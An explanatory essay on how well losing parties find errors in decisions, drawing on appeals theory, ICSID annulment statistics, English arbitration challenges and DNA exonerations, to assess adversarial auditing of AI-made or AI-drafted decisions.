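# How well losing parties find errors, and what this means for checking AI decisions

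## Why a losing party looks for errors, and what its challenges measure

Courts, arbitrators, benefit agencies, insurers and online platforms make decisions that somebody loses, and the loser can usually ask for a second look. A litigant can appeal to a higher court, and a person refused a benefit can ask the agency for a review. A company that loses an arbitration, a private proceeding before judges whom the parties choose and pay, can ask a court to annul, or cancel, the award. Annulment is usually based on a defect of procedure or power, such as the arbitrators ruling on a question nobody had put to them, and not on a wrong result. Here, *challenge* means any formal request by a party to correct a decision.

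People who lose a case have a reason to look for mistakes in the decision, and they already know the facts. How many of the mistakes do they find, which kinds do they miss, and why?

Lawyers have long cared how well losing parties find errors, and software has made the question urgent for others. Programs now make or draft more decisions than any staff of neutral reviewers could reread. *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, by three researchers at Meta (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), reports that in the moderation of online posts, automated systems decide essentially every eligible item, and people have moved from deciding cases to sampling decisions and estimating their quality. Those people share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they measure, so they can miss a fault in the rulebook.

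Length also makes decisions harder to check. To check a long arbitral award against thousands of pages of evidence, a neutral reviewer has to learn the case from scratch, while the losing party already knows it, including whether the delivery was late or the patient could walk. Adversarial auditing, which means checking decisions by giving someone a stake in showing that they are wrong, would apply that knowledge to decisions that an AI system made or drafted. Whether it can work depends on how well losing parties find errors. The best evidence is how human losing parties have used the challenges available to them, but that evidence is easy to misread.

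### Why the victims of error might be the ones who appeal

In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Shavell (1995) makes the standard case for relying on losing parties to find errors. He asks why a society should pay for a second tribunal when it could spend the money on a better first one. Extra care at the first stage adds expense in every case. Litigants already have information about which decisions are wrong, and a right of appeal uses it at low cost because the higher tribunal hears only the cases that losers bring.

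The saving depends on losers with good grounds appealing more readily than losers without. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, put the condition in three letters. Let $R_c$ be what a loser can expect to gain from an appeal if the first tribunal made an error, $R_n$ the expected gain if it did not, and $c$ the cost of appealing. A reviewer with any skill reverses wrong decisions more often than right ones, so $R_c > R_n$. If the cost falls between the two,

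$$R_c > c > R_n,$$

then victims of error appeal and nobody else does. If appealing is so cheap that every loser would try it, the state can add a fee $f$ such that $R_c > c + f > R_n$. If it is so dear that nobody would, a subsidy $s$ can bring $c - s$ into the same gap.

Suppose an agency denies a claim worth £1,000, and its reviewers reverse 80% of wrong denials and 10% of correct ones. A challenge is worth £800 on average to someone with a good claim and £100 to someone without one. If filing costs £50 in time and postage, both will file. Adding a fee between £50 and £750 would leave only the person with the good claim a reason to file. If a challenge instead requires £900 of a lawyer's time, neither will file, but a subsidy between £100 and £800 would give only the person with the good claim a reason to.

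A second claimant might have a claim worth £100. With the same reviewers, a challenge is worth £80 to this person if the denial was wrong and £10 if it was right. Because a challenge already costs £50, a fee above £30 would deter this person even if the denial was plainly wrong. But the fee must be at least £50 to deter hopeless challenges over £1,000 claims, so no single fee suits both. Shavell's 1995 article considers both differences between litigants and the possibility that they don't know whether an error occurred.

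The United Kingdom ran something close to a trial of this idea. From July 2013 the government charged people who brought claims to employment tribunals a total of £390 for simpler claims and £1,200 for the rest. These were first claims, not appeals, but one stated aim was to deter claims without merit, which is the purpose Shavell gives to a fee. The UK Supreme Court reviewed the results in its 2017 judgment in a case brought by the trade union UNISON. Claims fell by 66–70% and stayed down; according to the government's own review, a better economy might account for a fall of about 8%. Small claims fell most. Among successful race discrimination claims, the share that ended in an award of less than £3,000 fell from 34% to 8%. The proportion of claims that succeeded also fell, and the Lord Chancellor, the minister defending the fees, accepted that there was no basis for concluding that only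 stronger cases were going ahead. The fees deterred people with small claims or little money, and neither seems to have had much to do with whether they were right.

*A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (Schwartz, 1995) raises a different objection, about the reviewer. If only victims of error appeal, a judge who understands this can reverse every appeal without reviewing the case. Once judges do so, every loser gains by appealing, and appeals no longer separate victims of error from other losers. Shavell replied that appeal judges base their decisions on what happened at trial. Teachers of civil procedure whom he consulted agreed that it would be unseemly, and perhaps grounds for reversal, for a judge to cite the mere fact of an appeal as a reason. Schwartz had anticipated this reply, and thought a rational judge would have no reason to follow such a rule when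 deciding an appeal.

The evidence supports Shavell here, since appeal courts do not reverse automatically. But it also counts against the original argument. According to Shavell's *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (2010), about three-quarters of appeals in the United States failed. If the fee deterred weak appeals, most would succeed. The filing fee in the federal appeals courts was then $450, and appellants pay neither the other side's costs nor the court's. In Shavell's example, an appeal costs $100,000 in total, of which the appellant pays $40,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000. The appellant will go ahead with a 16% chance of winning, but the appeal is worth its cost to society only if the chance is above 40%.

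Some of the three-quarters of those appellants who failed may still have found real errors, because every reviewing body works under a standard of review, the rule that sets which errors it may correct and how plain they must be. A court may doubt a finding of fact and still have to leave it alone. In the mid-2000s, appeals courts in France and Germany reversed about half of the decisions that came to them, but this doesn't show that French and German trial judges were more than twice as bad as American ones.

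Losing parties can also improve decisions without filing an appeal. Shavell (2006) argued in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that the threat of an appeal gives adjudicators a reason to decide well in the first place, and that few appeals need occur when adjudicators anticipate them correctly. A low number of challenges may therefore come from careful decision-makers or from losers who have given up.

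### Why disputed cases do not stand for the rest

Eleven years before Shavell's article, two American scholars had examined a related problem: which disputes get as far as a judgment. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, pictured every dispute as a point on a line, with the legal standard as a fixed mark. On one side of the mark the plaintiff would win, on the other the defendant. Each party sees where its case lies, but with some error. They settle unless the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chances, $P_p$, exceeds the defendant's estimate of the same thing, $P_d$, by enough to outweigh the savings from settling:

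$$P_p - P_d > \frac{C - S}{J},$$

where $C$ is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, $S$ their combined cost of settling, and $J$ the sum at stake.

Close cases are more likely to go to trial than clear ones. The same misjudgment of a case's strength changes a party's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning far more near the decision standard than far from it. Klerman and Lee (2025) give an example in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*. If the plaintiff thinks the case sits exactly on the standard, the plaintiff's estimate is 50%. A defendant who places the case one standard deviation lower estimates 16%, and that 34-point gap is likely to lead to a trial. If the plaintiff instead places the case two standard deviations below the standard and the defendant places it three below, their estimates are 2.2% and 0.1%, so they nearly agree and are likely to settle.

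Priest and Klein famously predicted from this that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs would win about half of all trials. Most later models do not support the prediction, and nearly all studies that test it find a different figure. The simpler point that tried cases are "neither a random nor a representative sample" of disputes has held up. This is called selection. Challenged decisions differ from unchallenged ones, so neither group represents all decisions.

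The selection of cases for trial does not always skew results in the same direction. Klerman and Lee describe a study of medical malpractice in which experts read the files of both settled and tried claims. Claims that involved a real medical error went to trial 10% of the time, compared with 23% of claims that did not, so someone who studied only the trials would have thought doctors better than they were. Klerman's own study of private prosecutions in thirteenth-century England found the opposite. For a while judges took jury verdicts even where the parties had settled, and juries found defendants guilty in 82% of the litigated cases and 37% of the settled ones. At least one study, of contingent-fee cases in New York City, found hardly any selection.

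Benefit agencies and online platforms seldom bargain with the people they refuse, so Priest and Klein's mechanism does not carry over to them directly. Other mechanisms still affect which mistakes enter the record of challenges. An obvious mistake is easier for the loser to spot and challenge, but a clerk can also fix it after one phone call, before it is recorded as a challenge. We cannot tell from the challenged cases alone which effect is larger. Klerman and Lee think Priest and Klein went too far in holding that win rates support no inferences. Under plausible assumptions, comparing win rates across decision-makers or over time can still be informative, though a single rate is much harder to interpret.

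### The steps from an error to its correction

Most of the selection happens before anybody files anything. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) divided the path to a dispute into naming (noticing an injury), blaming (holding somebody responsible) and claiming (asking for a remedy). In their example, a shipyard worker installs insulation for ten years and takes breathing trouble for granted as part of the job. Asbestosis led to no claims until workers stopped taking such trouble for granted. The three scholars held that only a small fraction of injuries ever become disputes and that most drop out at the early stages. Kritzer, who built on their work, calls the first obstacle the "recognition barrier".

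For a wrong decision, the path to correction has six steps.

1. The loser learns of the decision. A letter to an old address can end the matter, and so can a benefit that shrinks without any letter at all.
2. The loser sees the reasons. A bare refusal, or a code number, gives nothing to check against the facts.
3. The loser suspects an error. People know their own lives, so they may well catch a wrong date or an income they never earned. A misapplied regulation is harder for them to see. A lawyer can catch some errors that a claimant cannot, among them the hallucinated citation, a reference produced by AI to a case, quotation or source that does not exist.
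4. The loser can afford to challenge. Of 83,000 people who notified the UK's employment conciliation service of a claim in 2014/15, the government estimated that around 8,000 went no further because they said they could not afford the tribunal fees.
5. A reviewer agrees, and has the power to act. The standard of review does its work at this point.
6. The correction reaches similar cases. If a program has applied one wrong rule to 5,000 people, a successful challenge may repair a single file.

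Shavell observed that a reversal may clarify the law or improve later decisions, but that these benefits ordinarily go to people other than the appellant, who therefore has no reason to pay for them.

Some victims of wrong decisions drop out at each step before a challenge, and these losses multiply. Suppose that nine in ten victims learn of the decision, eight in ten of those see usable reasons, six in ten of those suspect an error, and seven in ten of those can afford to act. Although none of these rates is very low, together they mean that only 30% of wrong decisions are challenged. If reviewers then correct eight in ten of the challenged decisions, 24% of all wrong decisions are corrected.

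The early losses also limit what help at the later stages can do. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that fee waivers and small-claims courts mostly help people who have already recognised their injury and blamed someone for it, and so may widen the gap between them and everyone else. Shavell's subsidy may have the same problem.

### Three rates, and why the records fix only two

Three different quantities go by names like "appeal success" or "error rate", and confusing them is the commonest mistake in reading challenge records.

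- The *challenge rate* is the share of eligible decisions that losers challenge.
- The *reversal rate* is the share of challenged decisions that a reviewer changes or cancels.
- The *detection rate* is the share of all wrong decisions that losers challenge and reviewers correct.

Suppose an agency denies 10,000 claims, and 1,000 of those denials are wrong. Claimants challenge 300 of the wrong denials and 200 of the right ones. Reviewers reverse 240 of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 20 of the right ones. The agency records 500 challenges and 260 reversals, a challenge rate of 5% and a reversal rate of 52%.

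Of the agency's 10,000 denials, 1,000 were wrong, an error rate of 10%. The reversal rate is much higher because claimants with good grounds were much more likely to complain, so a newspaper that confused the two rates might report that the agency gets half its decisions wrong. The agency might make the opposite mistake and claim an error rate of 2.6%, because it reversed only 260 denials. That figure leaves out the 700 people with good claims who never complained and the 60 whom reviewers turned away. Reviewers reversed 240 of the 1,000 wrong denials, a detection rate of 24%.

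If only 400 of the 10,000 denials were wrong and everything else stayed the same, the records would not change.

| | If 1,000 denials were wrong | If 400 denials were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 500 | 500 |
| Reversals | 260 | 260 |
| Challenge rate | 5% | 5% |
| Reversal rate | 52% | 52% |
| Wrong denials that nobody challenged | 700 | 100 |
| True error rate | 10% | 4% |
| Detection rate | 24% | 60% |

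Losing parties find errors poorly in one agency and fairly well in the other. The agencies differ only in the 9,500 people who did not challenge, and a challenge record has no information about them. Even an analyst who knew that 240 of the reversals were deserved and 20 were not could conclude only that the detection rate is between 2.4% and 100%.

Unchallenged decisions have to be checked too, and the direct way is a random audit, which rechecks decisions drawn by chance, whether or not anyone complained. In a sample of 500 unchallenged denials from each agency, a careful auditor would expect to find about 37 wrong ones in the first and about 5 in the second, which is enough to tell the agencies apart. Another method is to seed errors, planting known mistakes to see whether checkers find them. This suits a test of reviewers, but it would be hard to defend planting wrong denials on real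 claimants to see who complains.

### What a count of reversals does establish

Challenge records cannot supply an estimate of how many decisions were wrong, but they can supply a minimum. Agarwal and colleagues give the argument in a few lines. Suppose the reviewer saw the same evidence as the first decision-maker and applied the same rule, and suppose each reversal matches a different decision in the group under study. Then every correct reversal picks out one wrong decision. If $R$ is the number of reversals and $F$ the number of wrong decisions,

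$$R \leq F.$$

The floor doesn't depend on who challenges or why. If only the rich complain, or only the angry, $R$ is smaller than it might have been and the floor is lower, but it still holds. The same is true if someone counts early, while challenges are still arriving. The authors write, "Selection makes a bound loose; it does not reverse it." They use the floor to test whether a platform has stayed within the error rate it declared in advance.

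The conditions are easy to break. If a claimant wins on review with a doctor's letter that the first official never saw, the reversal does not show that the official erred on the file as it stood. A reviewer who restores benefits whenever in doubt is applying a more generous rule than the first official did, so those reversals do not count either. A reversal this year of a decision made last year also does not count if the comparison is with this year's decisions.

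Reviewers also make mistakes of their own, like the 20 undeserved reversals in the example. Write $\varepsilon$ for the share of reversals that do not reflect a genuine error, and the floor becomes

$$F \geq (1 - \varepsilon)R.$$

Each agency in the table had 260 reversals, 20 of them undeserved, so $\varepsilon$ is 7.7% and the floor is 240 wrong denials. An analyst who does not know $\varepsilon$ can assume a pessimistic value. If a fifth of the reversals were undeserved, the floor would be 208.

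The number of successful challenges gives only a minimum for the number of errors. A low number doesn't prove that errors were rare, because a reviewing body can lower it by granting fewer challenges. This can also happen unintentionally. If the first officials learned the regulation from a manual that misstates it, reviewers who learned from the same manual will make the same mistake and uphold the denial, so the error will never be counted.

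## Challenges to arbitral awards made by human arbitrators

Most of the steps at which victims of error drop out hardly matter when the loser is a government or an energy company, because it receives the award with its reasons, already employs lawyers who know the file, and can pay for a challenge. Losing parties in investment arbitration therefore have about as good a chance of finding errors as losing parties anywhere. The main venue is the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank. Its tribunals decide claims by foreign investors that a state broke a treaty, a contract or its own investment law. About one in ten of the cases they have decided ended in an award of $100 million or more.

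ICSID (2026) counts 523 awards under its founding Convention up to the end of 2025. A losing party who wants an award annulled applies to ICSID, which appoints a committee of three new people. These committees have rejected 119 applications and annulled 26 awards, 17 in part and 9 in full. About 50 more applications ended without a ruling, for example because the parties settled or the applicant stopped paying. Committees have annulled all or part of the award in 18% of the applications they ruled on, which is 5% of all awards.

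Losing parties often challenge awards. The figures in ICSID's *Updated Background Paper on Annulment* (2024) work out to 45 annulment applications for every 100 awards up to the end of 2023.

| Period | Awards | Applications for annulment | Awards annulled, in part or in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–2000 | 31 | 7 | 4 (13%) |
| 2001–2010 | 96 | 34 | 8 (8%) |
| 2011–2020 | 225 | 114 | 7 (3%) |
| 2021–2023 | 82 | 39 | 4 (5%) |

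Each column counts what happened within the period, so an award from 2010 and its annulment in 2012 fall in different rows. Losers used to challenge about a quarter of awards and now challenge about half, while the share that committees annul has fallen. But the early percentages rest on very few cases, and outcomes at ICSID vary a good deal from year to year. *ICSID Caseload Statistics 2026* (2026), a review of the newest figures by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that the share of decided cases in which tribunals upheld at least part of the claim fell from 57% to 37% in a single year.

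If Shavell's fee discourages weak challenges anywhere, it should do so here. An applicant pays $25,000 to file and then advances the whole cost of the proceeding. Committees had rejected 102 applications by the end of 2023. The applicant had to bear some or all of that cost in 86 of them, and also had to contribute to the other side's legal fees in 46. Even so, more than four in five decided applications fail. The sums at stake probably explain much of this, since a 5% chance of escaping a $100 million debt is worth $5 million.

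Delay could be another motive, because a committee can suspend enforcement of the award during the proceedings, which averaged 28 months in cases decided between April 2016 and the end of 2023. But states succeeded about as often as investors, filing 57% of the applications and winning 58% of the annulments. If states that owed money filed mainly to put off paying, they should lose more often than investors do.

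### The five grounds and what they leave out

Article 52 of the Convention lets a committee annul an award on five grounds:

- The tribunal was not properly constituted, for instance because one member was not entitled to be an arbitrator.
- The tribunal manifestly exceeded its powers.
- A member of the tribunal was corrupt.
- The tribunal seriously departed from a fundamental rule of procedure, such as the right of each side to a hearing.
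- The award does not state its reasons.

The drafters deliberately left a wrong result off the list of grounds, which they took from a 1953 United Nations draft on arbitration between states. The government experts negotiating the text voted 17 to 8 against a 1964 proposal to add the "manifestly incorrect application of the law". They also voted 23 to 11 to keep the word "manifestly" in front of "exceeded its powers". Aron Broches, the World Bank's general counsel, who chaired the talks, called mistakes of law and fact "an inherent risk in judicial or arbitral decision".

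The Convention does offer remedies for some other mistakes, which the annulment figures do not include.

| What went wrong | What the loser can ask for |
|---|---|
| A slip in arithmetic or copying | The tribunal corrects it |
| A question that the tribunal forgot to decide | The tribunal issues a supplementary decision |
| A decisive fact that came to light only afterwards | The tribunal revises the award |
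| One of the five grounds | A committee annuls the award, in part or in full |
| The tribunal misread a document or believed the wrong witness | Nothing |
| The tribunal applied the right law wrongly | Nothing, as a rule |

The last two rows cover much of what a layperson would call getting a case wrong. The losing party's advantage in finding errors is also greatest there, because nobody knows better which document the tribunal misread. An annulment committee doesn't re-examine the facts. Its hearing is usually a day or two of lawyers' argument, without witnesses of fact. The list makes no exception for an award that a tribunal drafted with AI.

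A losing party's knowledge of its own case is little help in finding facts that somebody concealed from it. The Convention partly allows for this. A party must normally apply for annulment within 120 days of the award, but if it alleges that an arbitrator was corrupt, the 120 days run from when the corruption is discovered. The right to apply still ends three years after the award, even if the discovery comes later.

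A committee has discretion to leave an award standing even if the applicant proves a ground for annulment. If it does annul the award, it cannot replace it with its own decision, so the parties have to take the dispute to a new tribunal.

### CMS v. Argentina

CMS Gas Transmission Company won an award against Argentina over its investment there. Argentina had argued that its economic crisis met the test for necessity, the rule that excuses a state from an obligation if breaking it was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave danger. The tribunal rejected this defence, and Argentina applied for annulment on the grounds that the tribunal had manifestly exceeded its powers and failed to state reasons.

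The committee, made up of two judges and a law professor, issued its decision on 25 September 2007 (ICSID, *CMS Gas Transmission Co. v. República de Argentina*, 2007). *CMS v. Argentina*, a case summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), reports that the committee found two manifest errors of law in the tribunal's treatment of necessity, but held that its "narrow and limited" mandate did not allow it to annul that part of the award. It did annul the tribunal's ruling on the umbrella clause, a treaty promise that the state will honour its other commitments to investors, because the tribunal had not explained that ruling. It left in place the finding that Argentina had treated the company unfairly.

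Argentina completed almost every step needed to get the errors corrected. It knew about the decision, read the reasons, found the mistakes, paid for a challenge and persuaded the reviewers that it was right. ICSID's statistics record the case as a partial annulment, and so as a success for the challenger, but they don't include the two errors on necessity.

Argentina pleaded the same defence, over the same crisis, in other arbitrations. In mid-2010, committees ruled on two of the resulting awards, which had favoured the energy companies Sempra and Enron. The Sempra committee, as Mahla quotes it in a case note, found that the tribunal had "made a fundamental error in identifying and applying" the law. It called this a manifest excess of powers and annulled the whole award. The Enron committee accepted that an error of law "would not be a ground for annulment", but found that the tribunal had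 adopted an economist's conclusions about the crisis without answering the legal questions involved in a necessity defence. The committee treated this as a failure to apply the law at all, according to Mondaq's *The recent annulments of two ICSID arbitral awards in Sempra*, and annulled part of the award.

Three committees thus treated much the same reasoning on the same defence in three different ways. An award can be annulled if the tribunal did not apply the right law, but not if it applied that law badly, and where the line falls depends on who sits on the committee. The distinction goes back to the negotiations of 1964, when an expert from Lebanon pointed out that a tribunal would be breaking the parties' agreement if it applied a law other than the one they had chosen. Broches accepted that this could be an excess of powers. ICSID's *Annulment Grounds in Concluded Proceedings* lists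 a committee upholding such a complaint as early as 1986, in a case between Amco Asia and Indonesia.

The rule also means that a loser whose real grievance is a legal mistake has to present it as an excess of powers or a lack of reasons, and some applicants have put their arguments under several grounds at once. The grounds cited are therefore weak evidence of which kinds of error losers had noticed.

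### England, where a loser may appeal on the law

English law lets losing parties challenge awards on more grounds than ICSID does. Under the Arbitration Act 1996, they can go to court if the tribunal had no jurisdiction (section 67), if there was a serious irregularity, including unfair procedure or fraud (section 68), or to appeal on a point of law (section 69). ICSID's drafters refused to allow something close to this last route. The parties can agree beforehand to give up section 69, and a loser who uses it needs the other side's consent or the judge's permission. The judge may grant permission only if the tribunal's answer looks obviously wrong or, where the question matters to the public generally, is at least open to serious doubt. The judge must accept the facts as the tribunal found them.

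*The Commercial Court Report 2024–2025* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026) gives the outcomes of challenges filed in London in the latest legal year and updates the previous year's figures.

| Route and year of filing | Filed | Succeeded, at least in part | Rejected | Settled, stayed, dropped or moved | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 67, 2023–24 | 24 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Section 68, 2023–24 | 39 | 8 | 7 | 18 | 6 |
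| Section 67, 2024–25 | 21 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 12 |
| Section 68, 2024–25 | 48 | 0 | 13 | 9 | 26 |
| Section 69, 2024–25 | 73 | 0 | 23 | 5 | 45 |

English courts do uphold some challenges, although the 2024–25 rows show that none of the 142 filed by losing parties that year had succeeded when the court compiled its figures. By then, 11 of the 63 challenges (17%) that losing parties had filed a year earlier under sections 67 and 68 had succeeded at least in part. 39 Essex Chambers' *Arbitration Act 1996*, a briefing by barristers, puts the success rate under those two sections at around 5% for a number of years.

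Timing probably accounts for some of the gap. A judge can dismiss a hopeless challenge without a hearing, while a good one has to wait for a hearing, so failures enter the count earlier. The court also describes all eight wins under section 68 as "partially successful", which may mean as little as one good complaint out of several. The court still calls the success rate low. Unlike ICSID's figures, the court's don't include the total number of awards. Arbitration in London is mostly private, so nobody can work out from these figures what share of awards losers challenge.

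Section 69 matters most here because it lets losers raise the kind of error that Argentina could not get corrected. Just over half of the latest year's challenges used it. Judges had ruled on permission in 39 of them and granted it in 18, so in nearly half they thought the tribunal's law was obviously wrong or at least seriously doubtful. ICSID's rules don't allow challenges for such errors. Only two of the appeals had reached a final ruling, and both failed. 39 Essex Chambers counted 52 appeals under the section in an earlier year, and only one of those decided by the time of the court's report had succeeded. So when losers can raise errors of law, judges take many of them seriously but finally accept few. Since these losers chose to appeal, the figures don't show how often tribunals in general get the law wrong.

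The grounds for challenge in Swiss and American law are closer to ICSID's. Switzerland's statute on private international law allows annulment for an improperly constituted tribunal, a wrong ruling on jurisdiction, a decision that goes beyond the claims or leaves one out, unequal treatment or denial of a hearing, and a conflict with public policy. The US Federal Arbitration Act lists corruption, fraud, evident bias, misconduct such as refusing to hear important evidence, and excess of powers. Neither list includes mistakes of fact or ordinary mistakes of law. A raw comparison of success rates between these countries and England would therefore mix differences in the quality of arbitrators with differences in the permitted grounds for challenge.

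### Two readings of a low annulment rate

ICSID's 5% annulment rate may mean that its tribunals rarely make serious errors. The parties pick most of the arbitrators, who know that a committee may review their awards. Losing parties are well equipped to find errors, and nearly half of them seek annulment. If tribunals often refused to hear one side or decided questions that nobody had put to them, so many well-funded challenges would surely have produced more than 26 annulments in over fifty years.

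For the five listed defects this is a strong argument, much stronger than it would be for a benefits office where hardly anybody complains. But it depends on how the committees decide. Their members come from ICSID's panel of arbitrators, many of whom have served on both tribunals and committees, so they may share the tribunals' sense of what is normal. An applicant may also prove a defect and still lose if the committee uses its discretion not to annul. Either would make 26 an undercount.

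Alternatively, serious errors may be common, but losing parties cannot raise them in annulment proceedings. If a tribunal heard both sides fairly and gave full reasons but valued a gas field at twice its worth, no committee could annul the award for that mistake. Large sums depend on such valuations. When ICSID tribunals have granted damages, they have awarded less than a tenth of the amount claimed in 21% of cases and more than three-quarters of it in another 21%. Some of that spread must come from inflated claims. But a valuation mistake could cost a party more than most breaches of procedure, and it would not appear in the annulment record.

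The two readings are about different errors, so both can be true. The annulment rate is fair evidence that tribunals seldom commit the listed faults, but it is hardly evidence of whether they decide correctly.

### What would tell them apart

The easiest test would use ICSID annulment decisions, which are all public, at least in extracts. Someone could read the 119 rejections, along with the partial annulments, and count the cases in which a committee named an error that it had no power to correct, as the CMS committee did. A large count would be good evidence that the rules hide serious errors. But the count would be a minimum, because some committees hold that they should not comment on points that make no difference to their decision, so a small count would prove little.

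Disputes that went to a new tribunal after an annulment give a hint about whether the listed defects are connected to wrong results. In at least four of them, somebody also challenged the second award. In Vivendi's case against Argentina, the investor challenged the first award and Argentina challenged the second. In Pey Casado's case against Chile, Chile challenged the first award and the investor challenged the second. In the Amco and Klöckner cases, one side challenged the first award and both sides challenged the second. In none of the four did the same party complain alone both times, which suggests that the new tribunals reached different results. The original defects may have led to wrong outcomes, or any two tribunals may often differ, as much over sound awards as over annulled ones.

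A random audit could settle that. Suppose an auditor drew 60 awards and gave the full record of each to two new panels that did not know the outcome. If both panels rejected the original result in only 3 of the 60 cases, the tribunals would deserve their reputation. If they did so in 15, most of the serious errors would be missing from the annulment rate. If the panels disagreed with each other as often as with the tribunal, many of the losers' complaints would concern questions on which competent people differ. Such an audit would be expensive, and the parties would have to hand over the record, which the winners would have no reason to do.

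## Wrongful convictions later disproved by DNA

Some American criminal convictions have had the kind of independent check that nobody has funded for arbitration. Since 1989, laboratories have compared DNA kept from old crime scenes with the DNA of people convicted of those crimes, and have shown that some of them were innocent. The tests don't rely on the jury, the witnesses or the judges who heard the appeals. Researchers can then go back to the earlier appeals and see how judges treated a verdict now known to be wrong.

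Hardly any losing party has a stronger motive to correct a decision than these defendants, who faced decades in prison or execution. Presumably each of them knew the verdict was wrong, but they knew much less about what had caused the error. A man who was at home on the night of the crime can't tell why the victim picked him out of a line-up, what the police left out of the file, or whether an analyst overstated a match. A company that loses an arbitration can find errors more easily, because it usually knows which documents the tribunal misread.

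*Judging Innocence* (Garrett, 2008) covers the first 200 people in the United States whom DNA tests cleared after conviction, the last of them in April 2007. They had been convicted of rape and murder, and 14 had been sentenced to death. Only nine had pleaded guilty. Eyewitnesses had wrongly identified 79% of them. Forensic evidence, mostly blood typing and microscopic hair comparison, had helped to convict 57%. Informants had testified against 18%, and 16% had falsely confessed.

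### How appeal judges ruled

Courts issued written decisions on the appeals of 133 of the 200. Garrett counted a reversal only if it led to a new trial and survived any further appeal. Eighteen of the 133 (14%) won a reversal. Seven more won a ruling that a higher court then overturned, and 93 got no relief of any kind.

None of the eighteen was acquitted at a retrial. Juries convicted twelve of them again, and DNA tests cleared the other six before they could be retried. In 1987 North Carolina's supreme court ordered a new trial for Ronald Cotton because the trial judge had excluded evidence that someone else had committed a similar crime nearby on the same night. A second jury also convicted him.

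A 14% reversal rate is high compared with the usual 1% to 2% when American prisoners challenge their convictions after the first appeal. Judges might have been picking up signs of innocence. To test this, Garrett excluded the death penalty cases and matched each remaining case with a randomly chosen appeal from the same state and year, involving the same crime, in which nobody had tested DNA.

| Group | Cases with written decisions | Convictions reversed |
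|---|---|---|
| Cleared by DNA, no death sentence | 121 | 11 (9%) |
| Matched cases, no DNA test | 121 | 12 (10%) |
| Cleared by DNA, death sentence | 12 | 7 (58%) |

So judges reversed the convictions of innocent people about as often as those of similar prisoners in general. After the first appeal, 31% of the innocent prisoners went on to a further round in the state courts, against 15% of the matched group, and 17% went on to a federal court, against 9%. Shavell's case for relying on losing parties requires reviewers to reverse wrong decisions more often than right ones. Here the innocent prisoners were more willing to challenge, as his theory predicts, but the reviewers do not seem to have recognised that they had good grounds.

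The comparison is probably unfair to the judges, though. An innocent person who won an appeal and then an acquittal never needed a DNA test, so Garrett's list leaves out these successes. Suppose judges reverse the convictions of 30 innocent people out of 100, and juries then acquit 20 of the 30. The other 80 still need a DNA test, and only 10 of them have won a reversal. A researcher who studied those 80 would report a reversal rate of 12.5% instead of the true 30%. Garrett acknowledges that nobody knows how many innocent people win without DNA. The sample is also so small that a real gap of five percentage points could go undetected, and the matched group may include innocent people too.

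The study therefore can't give a detection rate, but it is much better evidence of how appeals miss errors, because Garrett recorded what each prisoner argued and how the judges answered.

### What the prisoners could argue

An American appeal court mainly reviews whether the trial was lawful and leaves the jury to decide who committed the crime. A prisoner therefore has to name a legal mistake, because a claim of innocence alone gives the judges nothing to rule on.

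| What the prisoner argued | Raised it (of 133) | Won on it |
|---|---|---|
| The trial judge broke the state's rules of evidence | 80 | 6 |
| The evidence was too weak for any reasonable jury to convict | 60 | 1 |
| The defence lawyer was incompetent | 38 | 4 |
| The police steered the eyewitness | 29 | 0 |
| The police or prosecutors withheld helpful evidence | 21 | 3 |
| The police coerced a confession | 16 | 0 |
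| New evidence showed innocence, under state law | 16 | 0 |
| The Constitution forbids punishing an innocent person | 5 | 0 |

Arguing on appeal that the evidence was too weak comes closest to claiming innocence. But the judges must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution and ask whether any rational juror could have convicted. Testimony from a confident but mistaken witness easily meets that test.

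With confessions, too, the actual error may not be one that a prisoner can challenge. A prisoner can argue that the police used force or failed to give the required warnings, but the Constitution offers no remedy for a confession merely because it is false. Of twenty people who had falsely confessed and whose appeals produced written decisions, ten challenged their confessions on the grounds the law allows, and none won on those grounds.

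Only 33 of the 133 raised any claim related to innocence, so judges had no such claim to rule on for the other 100. Most of the 133 probably had no new evidence to present before the DNA test. Garrett also suggests that some thought such a claim futile, and the table supports their view.

Deadlines discouraged them further. Virginia barred motions based on new evidence more than 21 days after trial unless the prisoner met strict conditions. Yet missed deadlines and other procedural faults account for only part of the losses in the written decisions. Courts cited such a fault in 30% of the cases, but in 132 of the 133 cases a court also ruled on the substance of at least one argument.

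Sometimes the decisive evidence existed before anyone could get a useful result from it. Larry Youngblood challenged his conviction because the police had stored the attacker's biological traces so badly that they degraded. The US Supreme Court rejected his claim in 1988 because he could not show that the police had acted in bad faith. Twelve years later, a laboratory used better technology to test the same degraded samples, and the result cleared him.

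### Errors excused as harmless

A prisoner who finds a legal mistake must still get past harmless-error review. Under this rule, a court lets a conviction stand despite a constitutional mistake if the state shows, beyond a reasonable doubt, that the mistake did not contribute to the verdict. Without such a rule, any small mistake in a long trial could force a new trial. For claims about incompetent lawyers or withheld evidence, the prisoner must show a reasonable probability that the trial would otherwise have ended differently.

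Judges used the harmless-error rule against 43 of the 133 innocent people. In 21 of these cases, a court agreed that the prisoner's complaint was valid but still refused relief. Those 21 were about a third of all the prisoners who persuaded any court that they had a valid complaint.

The rule works badly when several pieces of evidence are wrong at once. Suppose a jury heard from a mistaken eyewitness and from an analyst who overstated a hair match. The appeal judges accept that the hair evidence was unsound, but conclude that the jury would have convicted anyway because the eyewitness was confident. If the prisoner had challenged the identification instead, the hair match would have made that error look harmless. This happens because the judges examine the errors one at a time and assume the rest of the evidence is sound. The Supreme Court has warned judges against simply weighing the remaining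 evidence of guilt in this way, but Garrett found that judges often did not explain why an error was harmless.

The jury that convicted Larry Holdren heard false testimony about a hair comparison. A first DNA test had already contradicted that testimony when a federal appeals court considered his case in 1994, but the judges called the discrepancy harmless.

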